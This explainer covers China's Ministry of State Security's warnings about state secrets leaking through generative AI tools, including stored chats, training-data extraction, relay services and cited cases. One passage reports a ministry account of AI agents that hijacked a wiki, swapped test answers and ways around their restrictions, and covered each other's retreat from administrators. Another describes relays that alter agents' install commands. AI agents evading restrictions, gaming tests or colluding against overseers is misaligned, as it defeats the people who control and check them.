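# China's Ministry of State Security on generative AI and leaks of state secrets

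## The ministry and its public warnings about AI

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Since 2023 it has used a public account on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, to warn officials, researchers and employees that AI tools can leak state secrets. The ministry can also detain the people it advises. "AI tool" here means any program that sends a user's text, image or voice to a generative model, such as a chatbot, a writing assistant or a program that reads text from photographs. Most of the account's posts are about espionage in general.

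The Chinese government set up the ministry in 1983 from the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department and the counter-intelligence branches of the police ministry. It is formally a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, but in practice it answers to the party. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) places it under the party's top political-legal body. The ministry spies abroad, looks for foreign spies at home and runs its own police force. Outside estimates of its staff range from 110,000 to 800,000.

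The ministry opened its WeChat account in the summer of 2023, a few weeks after a broadened Counter-Espionage Law took effect. In *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, Martin Purbrick (2025) explains that most Chinese citizens knew little about the ministry and feared it. Like security services elsewhere, he writes, it wanted to look professional and win legitimacy as a protector. It also wanted its warnings to reach all of society, not only party cadres and government officials, and it wanted ordinary people to report what they saw. Reports go to a hotline, 12339. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes a uniformed, AI-generated presenter on the account whose badge carries the hotline's number.

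State media reprint the ministry's posts within hours, so few people need to follow its account to see them. On 17 September 2026 the ministry published a post about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The state broadcaster CCTV put the text in its news app, and China Youth Daily's website reprinted it from there (央视新闻, *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节*, 2026). That copy still had a disclaimer from a third outlet, Upstream News, at the end. By 9:04 the same morning, the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网 (2026) had the text too. Both sites used a headline in which the ministry "discloses details" of an incident, although the ministry's post began by noting that the incident was already attracting wide attention. English-language state papers such as Global Times and China Daily then summarise selected posts, often with comments from academics. Purbrick thinks this coverage is probably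 coordinated. Anyone tracing a claim back to the ministry has to work through several copies, and the date on a reprint may not be the date of the post.

### The secrecy administration and its own account

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which administers China's secrecy law, issues warnings very similar to the ministry's through its WeChat account, 保密观 (Baomiguan). On 19 May 2026 the account warned of new leak risks from AI, drones and internet-connected devices, as Global Times' *China's secrecy authority warns of AI-, drone-related leak risks* (2026) reported. The account gave the example of a person who had illegally photographed an aircraft carrier from a drone. A short notice of December 2026, 保密观's *警惕涉密信息泄露风险！这些事AI大模型不能做* (2026), states more bluntly that nobody may upload, paste or send classified content to any AI tool, whether as a document, a picture or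 a voice recording.

Press reports often credit the ministry with the secrecy administration's warnings, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because both publish on WeChat about the same dangers and the same news sites copy both. The distinction matters because their concerns differ. The secrecy administration is responsible for the rules on handling classified material, and its notices read like rules. The ministry catches spies, and its warnings tend to focus on who might collect the material once it has leaked.

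Both use three terms repeatedly in their warnings. A state secret is information that an authorised body has classified under the secrecy law as top secret, highly secret or secret. A work secret is official information that is not a state secret but whose disclosure would still harm a public body's work. An unfinished internal draft might be one, so an office worker who has never seen a classified file may still handle work secrets every day. Classified personnel are people whose jobs give them access to state secrets, and the law places special duties on them. The ministry's AI posts also cover trade secrets and personal data, which need not be official information.

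### The posts on AI since 2023

The ministry published its first general warning about AI on 16 November 2023, the day after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in San Francisco. It named ChatGPT as an example and wrote that the technology "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future". Cai reports in the South China Morning Post article *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* that the ministry listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation among the dangers, along with effects on the economy and the armed forces. The ministry proposed tighter laws, international governance and a crackdown on crime, which gave employees who used chatbots little to act on.

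On 4 August 2024 the ministry turned to office software, and so to the programs people use for everyday paperwork.

The ministry returned to AI on 15 October 2024 with a post about personal data. It warned that tools for generating conversation and text can collect and store what users tell them, as Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) reported. The ministry added that such tools may infer sensitive facts from data about people involved in confidential work. The same post covered false information, hacked smart-home devices and cars, phishing, and recommendation systems that narrow what people read.

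In July 2025 the ministry addressed new employees. The subject suits the hiring season, when people with no experience of secrecy rules start handling other people's documents. On 14 June 2026, during the next hiring season, a Sina news account carried 央视网's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026), a CCTV report of ministry advice to newcomers. Its headline was about a member of a research institute who had leaked secrets by using AI software against the rules.

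In a post of 5 August 2025, the ministry also warned that false and biased text gets into training data and makes models less reliable (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It cited research in which only 0.01 per cent false text in the training data raised harmful outputs by 11.2 per cent. It also described "recursive pollution", in which false content produced by one model enters the training data of later models and the errors compound. It listed market manipulation, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses among the possible results. The ministry proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning.

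This post on data pollution is part of the ministry's thinking about AI, but it has little to do with leaks. A leak sends a user's information to a company's servers and perhaps onward, while data pollution puts bad information into a model, which then passes it to users. Cleaning the training data therefore does not protect a document that somebody uploads, nor does keeping secrets out of a chatbot prevent data pollution.

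On 8 June 2026, the ministry again warned about leaks, this time through relay services, which it calls "AI transfer stations". These third parties pass users' requests to many AI models through one interface. Chinese developers use them to reach American models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, whose makers do not officially support users in mainland China. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the ministry acknowledged that some operators are legitimate and that relays are convenient and cheap. But it said others lack proper qualifications, or keep users' data on their servers without adequate encryption, where it could leak or be sold. In its analysis *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), the regulatory news service MLex interprets the warning as a sign that Beijing is extending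 its scrutiny from the companies that develop AI to the businesses that connect users with it.

On 17 September 2026 the ministry published a post on AI agents, most of it about agents escaping control. It said that agents linked to OpenAI had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June while carrying out test tasks, and had left more than ten thousand messages there, swapping answers to the tests and ways around their restrictions. The post ended with advice that also relates to leaks, telling users to set firm limits on what an agent may do and not to give it free use of their accounts and data. Agents change the older warning somewhat, because a chatbot receives what its user chooses to paste, whereas an agent with broad permissions can fetch files that the user never thought about. Three days later AFP reported, in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*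 (2026), that agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's biggest concerns.

Over these three years, the focus of the ministry's warnings shifted from AI itself to the people who use it. In 2023 it wrote about AI as a force in national security. By 2025 it was addressing new employees, and by June 2026 it was addressing developers choosing where to buy access to a model. The shift was uneven, as the posts on training data and runaway agents returned to AI systems in general. But the advice on leaks became steadily more specific about habits at work.

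### Chen Yixin's article of September 2026

Four days before the post on agents, Chen Yixin, the minister and the ministry's party secretary, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the national internet regulator. In *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a report carried by Business Standard, Bloomberg called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology. Chen still supports developing AI in good order, through "high-level security and efficient governance" in David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

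Chen lists six risks. Political security comes first, then cyberattacks, and third the theft and leaking of secrets; after these he turns to foreign technology monopolies, social governance and war. The finance site 金融界, in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), printed the Chinese text of the list. The passage on secrets makes three separate charges:

- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI-driven web crawlers, data mining and profiling to gather key state data, trade secrets and citizens' personal information.
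- Some users in China, for want of security awareness, process sensitive information with foreign AI products and send data abroad, which has caused large-scale leakage.
- Open-source agents such as the "lobster" have structural weaknesses, so that outsiders can take remote control of a device's management permissions and users' sensitive information can leak.

OpenClaw, nicknamed "the lobster" in China because of its logo, is an agent that operates a computer by following plain-language instructions. China's cyber emergency response team had already described OpenClaw's default security settings as "extremely fragile" in March 2026, according to China Daily (2026).

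The familiar list of state data, trade secrets and personal information appears in the sentence about foreign spies. Bloomberg's summary kept that sentence but left out the careless users, whom the ministry's WeChat posts address. Chen's claim about these users is also the hardest to check. He says China had more than 500 million AI users by June 2026 and uses over 140 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) a day. He doesn't say how much data has left the country, and he names no incident. "Large-scale" may well be right, given how many people use these tools, but for now it is only the minister's assertion.

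### Public education and the charge of sensationalism

The ministry presents its messages as public education that teaches citizens how foreign intelligence services work so that they can protect themselves and the country. Purbrick accepts that the posts do educate, but he argues that they also set out to shock readers into believing that they live under constant threat from hostile foreigners, and that they encourage suspicion of the West, above all the United States. In one of his examples, an attractive "blogger" asks a student in Tibet to film places that turn out to be near military sites. Others involve card games with "problematic maps", smart televisions that show illegal foreign broadcasts, and a scholar whom a spy recruits on a tour of a foreign university. In a footnote, Purbrick concedes that the paranoia has grounds, because the US Central Intelligence Agency released recruitment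 videos aimed at Chinese nationals in May 2025.

None of his examples is about AI, and his description only partly fits the AI posts. Nearly all his stories begin with something foreign, such as a stranger's message, an invitation or a broadcast. A leak through an AI tool can begin with an employee in a hurry, without any spy being involved, and suspicion of foreigners would not prevent it. The June 2026 post on relay services is also fairly measured, since the ministry allowed that honest operators exist and objected to specific practices such as poor encryption. In China Daily's report on polluted data, the remark about foreign models producing separatist content came from a Beijing professor the paper interviewed, and Zou does not attribute it to the ministry.

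The warnings still usually mention foreign enemies. In October 2024 the ministry said that stored personal data was a danger because foreign intelligence agencies might collect or steal it, and it warned that "foreign hostile forces" might use recommendation systems for ideological infiltration. Chen blames foreign AI products for the outflow of data and does not mention domestic ones in that passage. The distinction makes some practical sense, because Chinese authorities have far less control over a server abroad. But typing a secret into a Chinese chatbot also sends it outside the office, which is presumably why the secrecy administration's ban covers all AI tools.

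Purbrick's criticism best fits the post on agents. The ministry wrote it like a spy thriller, with agents that "hijack" a site, recognise one another by code-like names and cover each other's retreat from the site's administrators. It also accused an American company of holding records of the behaviour for weeks without publishing them. The post's advice is ordinary computer security and does not depend on any view of the United States.

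## How entering a document into an AI tool can leak it

In a post of 4 August 2024, quoted at length in the Chinese edition of Global Times, the ministry said that some people who handle classified material put it into AI writing programs to save time, assuming that a fragment of a file could not give anything away. The ministry said they were wrong, because the programs automatically collect what users enter in order to learn from it, and foreign intelligence agencies can easily steal the data. For example, a single paragraph that an official pastes from a classified briefing to improve its wording might give the place and month of an equipment test.

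That explanation treats three separate events as one. The paragraph leaves authorised control as soon as the official sends it. It is exposed if outsiders, such as hackers or other customers, later become able to read it. A foreign intelligence service obtains it only if the service, or someone working for it, takes a copy. A secrecy officer may reasonably call the sending itself a leak. But sending needs only one careless person, while exposure and theft each need something more to go wrong, and there is less public evidence for them.

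### From the phone to the provider's servers

Anyone who has put spyware on the official's phone or stolen the login can read the paragraph while it is still on the phone. The assistant may also be a fake. 奇安信 (2025), a Chinese security company, counted 2,650 web domains imitating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek between 1 December 2024 and 3 February 2025, and found that their owners used them mainly for phishing and for squatting on the name. A user who types a secret into such a site gives it to a fraudster, and a foreign intelligence service could buy it from the fraudster or run the site itself.

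Encryption normally hides the text from the companies that carry it over the network. Li Baisong of Antiy, another Chinese security company, told Global Times that chat apps often encrypt messages but send attachments unencrypted to save resources. He also said the US National Security Agency uses a system called Quantum to break into other countries' carriers and collect traffic. To intercept the text in transit, a foreign service would need to be inside the network, and the app would have to send the text unencrypted. Li was talking about attached files, not text typed into an assistant, and he gave no figures for how many apps skip encryption.

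The provider's server then decrypts the paragraph, because the model works on plain text. The provider's systems can now read it, and so can employees with enough access. Li said it could leak from there through a prying insider or a break-in. If the provider is abroad, the government there may also be able to demand the data by law. Copies can remain in the chat history, server logs and backups, so deleting the chat on the phone may not remove them all.

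### Stored chats

Whether an AI provider keeps users' inputs on its servers depends on its terms, the type of account and often the user's settings. A company can also store a chat for months without training a model on it. The ministry's passage on AI writing named no program and quoted no terms, so it did not fully support the word "automatically". The August 2024 post also covered the file-transfer assistants in messaging apps, which the ministry considered especially risky when users had switched on cloud storage and use across several devices. TechNode (2024) reported that Tencent, which owns WeChat, replied within days that its own assistant was safe and that it did not store chat records on its servers.

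The best-documented exposure of stored chats happened at DeepSeek. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, checked about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses, then tried less common ports (numbered entry points to a server) and within minutes found a database that anyone could query without logging in. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to read passwords and files on the server. Wiz did no more than list what was there and alerted DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

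If the official had used DeepSeek that month, the paragraph could have been in those logs, though that doesn't mean anyone copied them. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse, but said it was very possible that somebody had found the database before Wiz, since ordinary scanning was enough to find it. 奇安信 wrote in a single paragraph both that more than a million sensitive records had leaked and that DeepSeek had averted a leak by taking the database offline.

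AI tools can also reveal stored data to people who weren't looking for it. In January 2025 the British software company Sage temporarily switched off Sage Copilot, an AI assistant for accounting, after a customer found other customers' data, such as invoices, in its answers. This incident and the DeepSeek one support the ministry's warning that stored inputs can be exposed. Neither is known to have involved a foreign intelligence service, though a service that had copied DeepSeek's logs would be unlikely to disclose it.

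### Training on what users type

The ministry's remark that AI programs learn from inputs suggests another danger, that a model trained on the paragraph could reproduce it in a stranger's chat. For this to happen, the provider would have to select the chat for training and fail to filter out the paragraph. The model would then have to memorise the paragraph well enough to reproduce it almost word for word, and a foreign intelligence service would have to find a prompt that makes it do so.

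Researchers call that last step extraction. In the standard test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Models memorise only part of their training data, but that part can be large. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), some leading commercial models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text. One of its experiments recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) through the public interface. However, newspaper articles probably occur many times in training data, whereas an internal briefing would not.

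Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repeating an item in the training data affects whether a model reveals it. They fine-tuned four small models, of one to two billion parameters, on 75,000 examples and mixed in 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the words just before an address or number and checked whether the model supplied the rest. They repeated the training with clipping, which limits how far any single example can change the model, and with differentially private training, which also adds random noise. The table gives the lowest number of repetitions at which they recovered at least half of the items.

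| Model | Ordinary training | With clipping | With clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | not reached | not reached | not reached |

With noise, nothing was recovered, even at 50 repetitions, although the models lost some performance on other tasks. VaultGemma did well throughout, perhaps because its makers had originally trained it with differential privacy.

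A paragraph that one official pastes once corresponds to the lowest number of repetitions in this experiment, well below the number at which half the items could be extracted. Some items may still leak at lower counts, and ten colleagues may each ask an assistant to polish the same briefing, which would raise the count. Commercial models are far larger, and larger models memorise more, but they also train on vastly more text, so the experiment's numbers should not be applied to them directly. The attacker in the experiment also already knew the words leading up to the secret, so a foreign service would need part of the briefing to begin with.

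*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, strongly resist extraction, even when memorisation is defined loosely. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA and did recover data, so the protection presumably depends on how often a secret recurs and how much the attacker knows.

It is hard to check whether a secret has got into a model, because a chatbot can repeat text from a prompt whether or not the model was trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT exactly repeats two passages from its prompt: a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data and some original prose that was not. If an official pastes a secret paragraph into a chatbot and asks for it back, an exact copy does not show that the model had already learned it, and the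 test sends the paragraph out a second time.

Stealing stored chats is far simpler for a spy than extracting a paragraph from a model. Theft also fits the ministry's sentence better, since the ministry wrote that foreign agencies steal the data and did not mention extraction. If the ministry meant theft, its point about fragments is plainly right, because if a fragment contains the place and month of the test, the provider's log does too. Laboratory experiments support the idea that a model might reveal a secret it was trained on, but the ministry gave no example of this.

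### Working out a secret from harmless details

In October 2024, the ministry warned that AI tools may infer secrets from personal data. Such inference is a form of aggregation, in which pieces of information that are harmless individually become sensitive when combined.

A foreign analyst might know that an institute will test its equipment at one of 50 sites in some week of the coming year, which leaves 50 × 52 = 2,600 combinations of site and week. Then one of the institute's engineers asks a chatbot how to avoid altitude sickness on a work trip, and only five of the sites are high enough for that to matter. Another engineer asks it to reword an email about being away for the first two weeks of May. If the analyst sees both messages, only 5 × 2 = 10 combinations remain, though neither engineer typed anything classified. The analyst could still be wrong, because the messages may have nothing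 to do with the test.

Only someone who holds both messages and knows that both senders belong to the institute can do this sum. A provider that has users' phone numbers or work emails could know this, and so could a thief who stole its logs. Another user of the chatbot normally could not, because chatbots do not usually draw on other people's chats when they answer.

*莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (PLA Daily, 2026) tells a similar story about a member of the People's Armed Police in Guangxi who wanted a better training plan. The soldier was about to give an AI app the course requirements, the assessment rules and a list of personal weak points. A platoon leader stepped in and explained that the questions, pieced together, might reveal training intensity and assessment standards. Some of the material, such as the standard for a five-kilometre armed run, was military information in its own right, so the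 story is only partly about aggregation.

The reasoning is sound. Intelligence analysts were piecing together scraps of information long before chatbots existed, and a model could make that work much easier by sorting through millions of chats. But the ministry gave no example of this happening and no measurement of how well AI tools do it, so for now the warning is supported only by the ministry's own assertion and common sense.

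### Relay services

If the writing assistant runs through a relay service, one more company can read the paragraph. The relay decrypts the request and sends it to the model's maker over a second connection. Encrypting both connections therefore does not stop the relay from reading or changing the text, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Some requests pass through several intermediaries, and the user does not see any of these steps.

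Besides poor encryption, the ministry's June 2026 post, which the state portal 中国网 reprinted in full, contains four charges against some of these services:

- They sell users' data to other model developers for training.
- They pass off cheap models as expensive ones.
- They contain back doors through which criminals can plant malicious code, steal passwords and keys, and control a user's device remotely.
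- They send data to servers abroad without the security assessment that the rules require.

The charge about cheap models has the firmest evidence, although it concerns fraud rather than leaks. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections to models at three popular relays, and 11 failed a check that the model was the one advertised. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the relays. The researchers also traced 17 relays used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identity could not be verified ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing, and it is not known what happened to their users' chats.

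Some resellers sell stolen access. NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* describes attackers who steal companies' login keys for AI models, pool them behind a relay and sell access to it. Customers of such a relay would be sending any text they entered to the thieves. QiAnXin reported that researchers found 55 apparently stolen DeepSeek keys in one group's system.

Liu and colleagues also found malicious relays in real use, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). These relays can steal secrets or tamper with the commands a model sends to a user's computer. A reworded paragraph can do little harm by itself, but an altered command is more dangerous because a coding agent will carry it out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives the example of a relay that changes an install command so that the agent fetches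 a malicious package with nearly the same name as the real one. A filter that checks only web domains would let the altered command through.

It is unclear how common this is. Wu and colleagues sent harmless coding and set-up requests to 20 relays and found no confirmed case of planted content in 3,332 responses. Four relays returned tool calls (requests for the user's software to take some action) even though the researchers had switched such calls off, but none did so when the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The team sent all its requests from the United States and chose relays with English websites that took credit cards or PayPal. The ministry was writing about relays that accept Chinese payment methods, and those may be better or worse.

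Nobody outside a relay can easily check the ministry's claim that relays resell chats, because a relay can store every message and still return perfect answers. Wu and colleagues left retention out of their tests for that reason. The ministry named no relay or buyer, so readers have only its word, though the claim is plausible for an anonymous operator who sells access below the official price.

In February 2025, according to NSFOCUS, a seller on a criminal forum offered data from OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several AI models. The seller claimed to have personal details of more than 30,000 users and over 34 million lines of their conversations, along with links to files they had uploaded. NSFOCUS could only guess how the thief got in. If the claim was true, anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, could have bought the conversations.

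A relay that really connects a user in China to Claude or GPT has to send the user's text to a foreign company, so the text leaves Chinese control whether or not the relay has completed any assessment for sending data abroad. A relay that secretly substitutes a Chinese model may keep the text in the country. American intelligence would still have to get any text sent abroad from the company, by legal demand, through an insider or by breaking in.

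### Tools on the user's own machines

An office can avoid providers and relays by running a model on its own computers. The document then stays in the office, provided the server is set up properly. During the rush to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, many people did not do this. QiAnXin (奇安信) searched the internet for servers running Ollama, a popular free program for running models locally, and found 6,449 active ones. Anyone could access 88.9 per cent of them, or about 5,700, without a password.

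An open server of this kind lets a stranger use the model, overload it or delete its files. The stranger may also be able to read the official's paragraph if the system stores chats or connects to the office's documents. 奇安信 listed data leaks among the dangers, but it reported cruder attacks, in which automated scripts found open servers and hijacked their computing power until some crashed. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its tone warrants some caution, but others can fairly easily repeat a count of open servers.

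Installing a local tool also carries risks. In early 2025, somebody uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to the main public library of Python code. Both contained code to collect settings from the user's computer, and developers often keep passwords and keys in those settings. NSFOCUS reported more than 200 downloads across 17 countries. QiAnXin thought the first package could not yet work as its maker intended and might have been a trial run.

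Closing the server to the internet helps a great deal, but attackers may still reach it through other systems. In a security test at a large company, 奇安信 staff broke into an internet-facing system, used another unknown flaw to take over the gateway through which administrators log in, and then gained full control of the software container that ran the company's model. 奇安信 noted that a real intruder could have read any sensitive data in the container. A capable foreign intelligence service could attempt the same attack, which would require no mistake by the official other than trusting the office's own machine.

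## The cases the ministry cites and the advice it gives

The ministry's main example of a leak through AI involves a researcher at a research institution, whom it calls Xiao Li, or "young Li". To save trouble when writing a research report, Xiao Li uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI app without permission, as material for the text. According to the ministry's two-sentence account, this leaked classified information in that field of research, and the authorities later dealt with Xiao Li "seriously".

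CCTV's report of the case dates from 24 July 2025, although a Sina account reprinted it on 14 June 2026 under a headline that called it the ministry's latest disclosure. The report says the ministry released the cases "today (24th)", and AFP's *China warns public workers against 'showing off' state secrets online* (2025) reported the same cases from Beijing on 24 July 2025.

The other two cases in the July 2025 post do not involve AI, but the ministry describes them more precisely. Xiao Tian talked about a major classified project while visiting a colleague, and a member of the colleague's family overheard from another room and posted the information online. Xiao Jiang, a new official, photographed the first page of a document classified as secret, the lowest of the three levels, and posted it on WeChat to show off. Xiao Tian and Xiao Jiang both received party and administrative sanctions.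 In Xiao Li's case, the ministry does not specify the classification level of the material or the kind of punishment.

The secrecy administration published the second AI case on its account 保密观 in June 2026. Xiao Wang, an official at a state body, tried a popular open-source AI tool on an internal file to work faster, without a security assessment or approval. The computer accepted connections from the public internet by default and had no access password, so attackers could freely enter the internal network. Someone using a foreign IP address downloaded sensitive material. The administration concluded that classified material had leaked and national security had been harmed, but did not mention any punishment.

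Beijing Daily reprinted that post on 23 June and credited only 保密观. The ministry may have told the story too, since the two bodies clearly share material. The post's other case is Xiao Li's, told in almost the same words as in 2025 and with no mention of the ministry. A reader following the news that June could have read about Xiao Li twice in nine days and counted two leaks. Retellings also add details that are not in the original. In the version by the technology site 快科技, Xiao Li found it tedious to sort the data by hand, and the institution itself imposed the punishment.

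### What the accounts leave out

Xiao Wang's story is plausible. In spring 2025 the ministry warned that nearly 90 per cent of privately deployed AI servers in China lacked adequate protection, according to MLex's *China urges stronger security for AI models* (2025). That figure is very close to 奇安信's count of open servers and may come from it. Some AI tools have no access control or password check by default (张, *AI配置失当酿成后门漏洞，内网数据裸奔外泄*, 2026), and some include a tunnelling function that can make a machine on an internal network reachable from outside. But the leak did not go through a model. Xiao Wang could have opened the network without typing anything into the tool, and any other badly configured server program might have opened it too.

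The description of the material also changes. Xiao Wang analysed an "internal" file, the intruder downloaded "sensitive" material, and in the last sentence the material is "classified". These may be different documents, because an intruder inside the network could take files that Xiao Wang had never touched, or the writer may have used the three words loosely. An internal file might be only a work secret, or not secret at all.

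A foreign IP address does not show that a foreign intelligence service was involved. Criminals also use foreign addresses, and an intruder in China can rent a server abroad. In Xiao Li's case, the ministry does not claim that anyone received the data, so "leaked" may mean only that the data reached the app's servers.

When a case involves a spy, the ministry says so explicitly. In a July 2026 post about outsourcing, it wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had recruited a contractor's technician who maintained a research institution's experimental database. The technician used remote access to download a huge amount of core research data and passed it to the agency, and state security officers later made an arrest. If the ministry had known that Xiao Li's case ended similarly, it would probably have said so.

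The ministry gave a much fuller account of a leak through a scanning app in April 2025. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns against scanning apps becoming 'enablers'* (2025) reported that a government employee had used an online app to digitise confidential meeting minutes. The app automatically backed up the scans to a cloud account. Attackers broke into the account by trying passwords until one worked, and found 127 classified documents from three years of scanning. The documents then appeared on foreign social media, so this leak went beyond the provider's servers. Global Times does not name the office or the app.

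The ministry has good reasons for withholding some details. If it named Xiao Li's institution and the app, a foreign service would know whose servers to break into and what to look for. Disclosing the year, the classification level or how investigators discovered the upload would reveal much less. The ministry disclosed the level in Xiao Jiang's case and the method of attack in the scanning case. It can also use cases that are already public, as its outsourcing post did with an example from the Supreme People's Court about a company that secretly copied more than 280,000 patients' records while running a data service for a hospital.

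Because the ministry left all this out, readers cannot tell whether Xiao Li used a Chinese or a foreign app, or whether anything happened to the data after the upload. The app's origin matters because the ministry often warns about foreign products.

### A case at CISA and one in a Beijing court

Politico reported a comparable American case, which was summarised by ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for Americans with security clearances. In 2025 the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT. The official had asked for permission to try ChatGPT, which the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, does not approve for its employees. Security controls flagged the documents, and the agency internally reviewed the possible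 damage. The documents were sensitive but unclassified, so the nearest Chinese equivalent would be work secrets.

The public therefore knows the agency, the tool, the kind of document and how the agency noticed in the American case, but only the kind of material in Xiao Li's. The American account still lacks much the same information as the Chinese ones, because ClearanceJobs does not report what the review found and has no evidence that a foreign service obtained the documents. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told the site that information in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all", which is a broader claim than the experiments on extracting training data support.

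A case in Beijing is even better documented because it went to court. Legal Daily's *利用AI辅助办公，员工因“泄密”被辞退* (2026) reports that a Ms Wu did compliance checks for an insurance company. In July 2024, on a manager's recommendation, she uploaded a table of audit problems she had compiled herself to an outside AI platform. The company dismissed her the next month, arguing that the platform kept users' data to improve its model and that outsiders might steal it. The ministry wrote almost exactly the same thing about AI writing programs that August.

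The Chaoyang District Court ruled the dismissal unlawful. Under the company's rules a breach had to be intentional, and Ms Wu had only wanted to do her job better. The company had no rule against outside AI tools and had given no training on them. It could not prove that the table was a core secret or that anything had leaked. The court refused to presume a serious breach merely because such platforms generally keep data. It ordered the company to keep Ms Wu on and to pay her lost wages and bonus.

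The dispute was about a company's rules, not state secrets, so a researcher in Xiao Li's position could hardly rely on the case. Still, the company made the same argument as the ministry, and the judge wanted evidence of an actual leak, which the company did not have.

### The advice

The ministry's basic rule, which predates chatbots, is that classified material must not go online. In August 2024 it told staff not to photograph or excerpt classified files for upload, and not to enter them into text-recognition or AI writing programs. In July 2025 it banned the use of AI tools for classified information on the internet or in any unclassified environment. In August 2026 it went further and told employees of party and government bodies and research institutes to keep "work materials" and "internal sensitive information" out of every internet AI tool.

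In December 2026, the secrecy administration banned putting classified files, images or speech into any AI tool. Taken literally, the ban is stricter than the ministry's 2025 wording, which does not rule out a model running on a network approved for classified work. 保密观 published the ban in only a few lines and a picture, so it may have left out the exceptions. In June it had written that there is no simple yes or no answer to whether government bodies may use AI, and that they should mark out forbidden areas and follow the rules elsewhere.

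The ministry gives other groups more practical advice.

| Audience | Advice | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New employees with access to secrets | Download AI apps from official sources, to avoid imitations. Keep documents and pictures of the workplace off social media. | July 2025 |
| Users of scanning apps | Choose security-certified apps from official stores, check what permissions they ask for and put passwords on shared files. | April 2025 |
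| Users of relay services | Choose authorised platforms with a direct official connection. Desensitise personal details and project material first. Change access keys regularly and turn off unnecessary data sharing. | June 2026 |
| The general public | Keep identity numbers, bank card numbers and home addresses out of AI apps. Grant as few permissions as possible and avoid foreign tools of unclear origin. | August 2026 |

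In March 2026 the ministry also published a safety manual for users of the agent OpenClaw that warned about malicious plugins and excessive permissions (MLex, *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*, 2026). The ministry tells people to call 12339 or use its website or WeChat account if they suspect that someone is collecting secrets or using a relay to steal them.

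### Following the advice at work

For a document marked as classified, the ban is easy to follow and hard to fault. It protects equally well against a thief, a careless provider and a model that memorises its training data, and the user does not need to understand any of these risks. Li Baisong of Antiy supported the ban in comments to Global Times on the August 2024 post, saying that people in sensitive work must always keep secrets off the internet. But he also said that people need to share files efficiently and that mobile working was already a fact. He wanted the authorities to make the rules more realistic so that the industry could build secure, compliant tools. For ordinary internal documents, he suggested email with encrypted attachments.

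Li's criticism was about file transfer, but it applies at least as well to AI writing. The ministry did not say whether Xiao Li's institution offered an approved tool for drafting reports. Under the August 2026 wording, a clerk may not use an internet chatbot even to tidy up a routine work document. The US Department of Homeland Security gives its staff its own chatbot, DHSChat, and has set up most of its AI tools to keep documents inside federal networks. An approved tool removes much of the temptation to break the rules, but evidently not all, since the acting head of CISA still wanted ChatGPT.

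The judge in Ms Wu's case similarly criticised employers for relying on blanket bans and punishment after the fact. The judge said they should instead list what is confidential, say which uses of AI they allow and train people accordingly. The judge also told employees to keep core secrets and unpublished data off public AI platforms.

Many developers use relays because they cannot get Claude or GPT officially, so they will find it hard to follow the ministry's advice to choose a platform with an official connection. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) describes a thriving grey market for such models. The ministry knows why developers use relays, because its own list of what attracts people to them includes getting around restrictions on access, authorisation and cross-border data. A developer who followed the advice strictly would mostly have to give up American models and use Chinese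 ones. The ministry may want this, but it did not say so.

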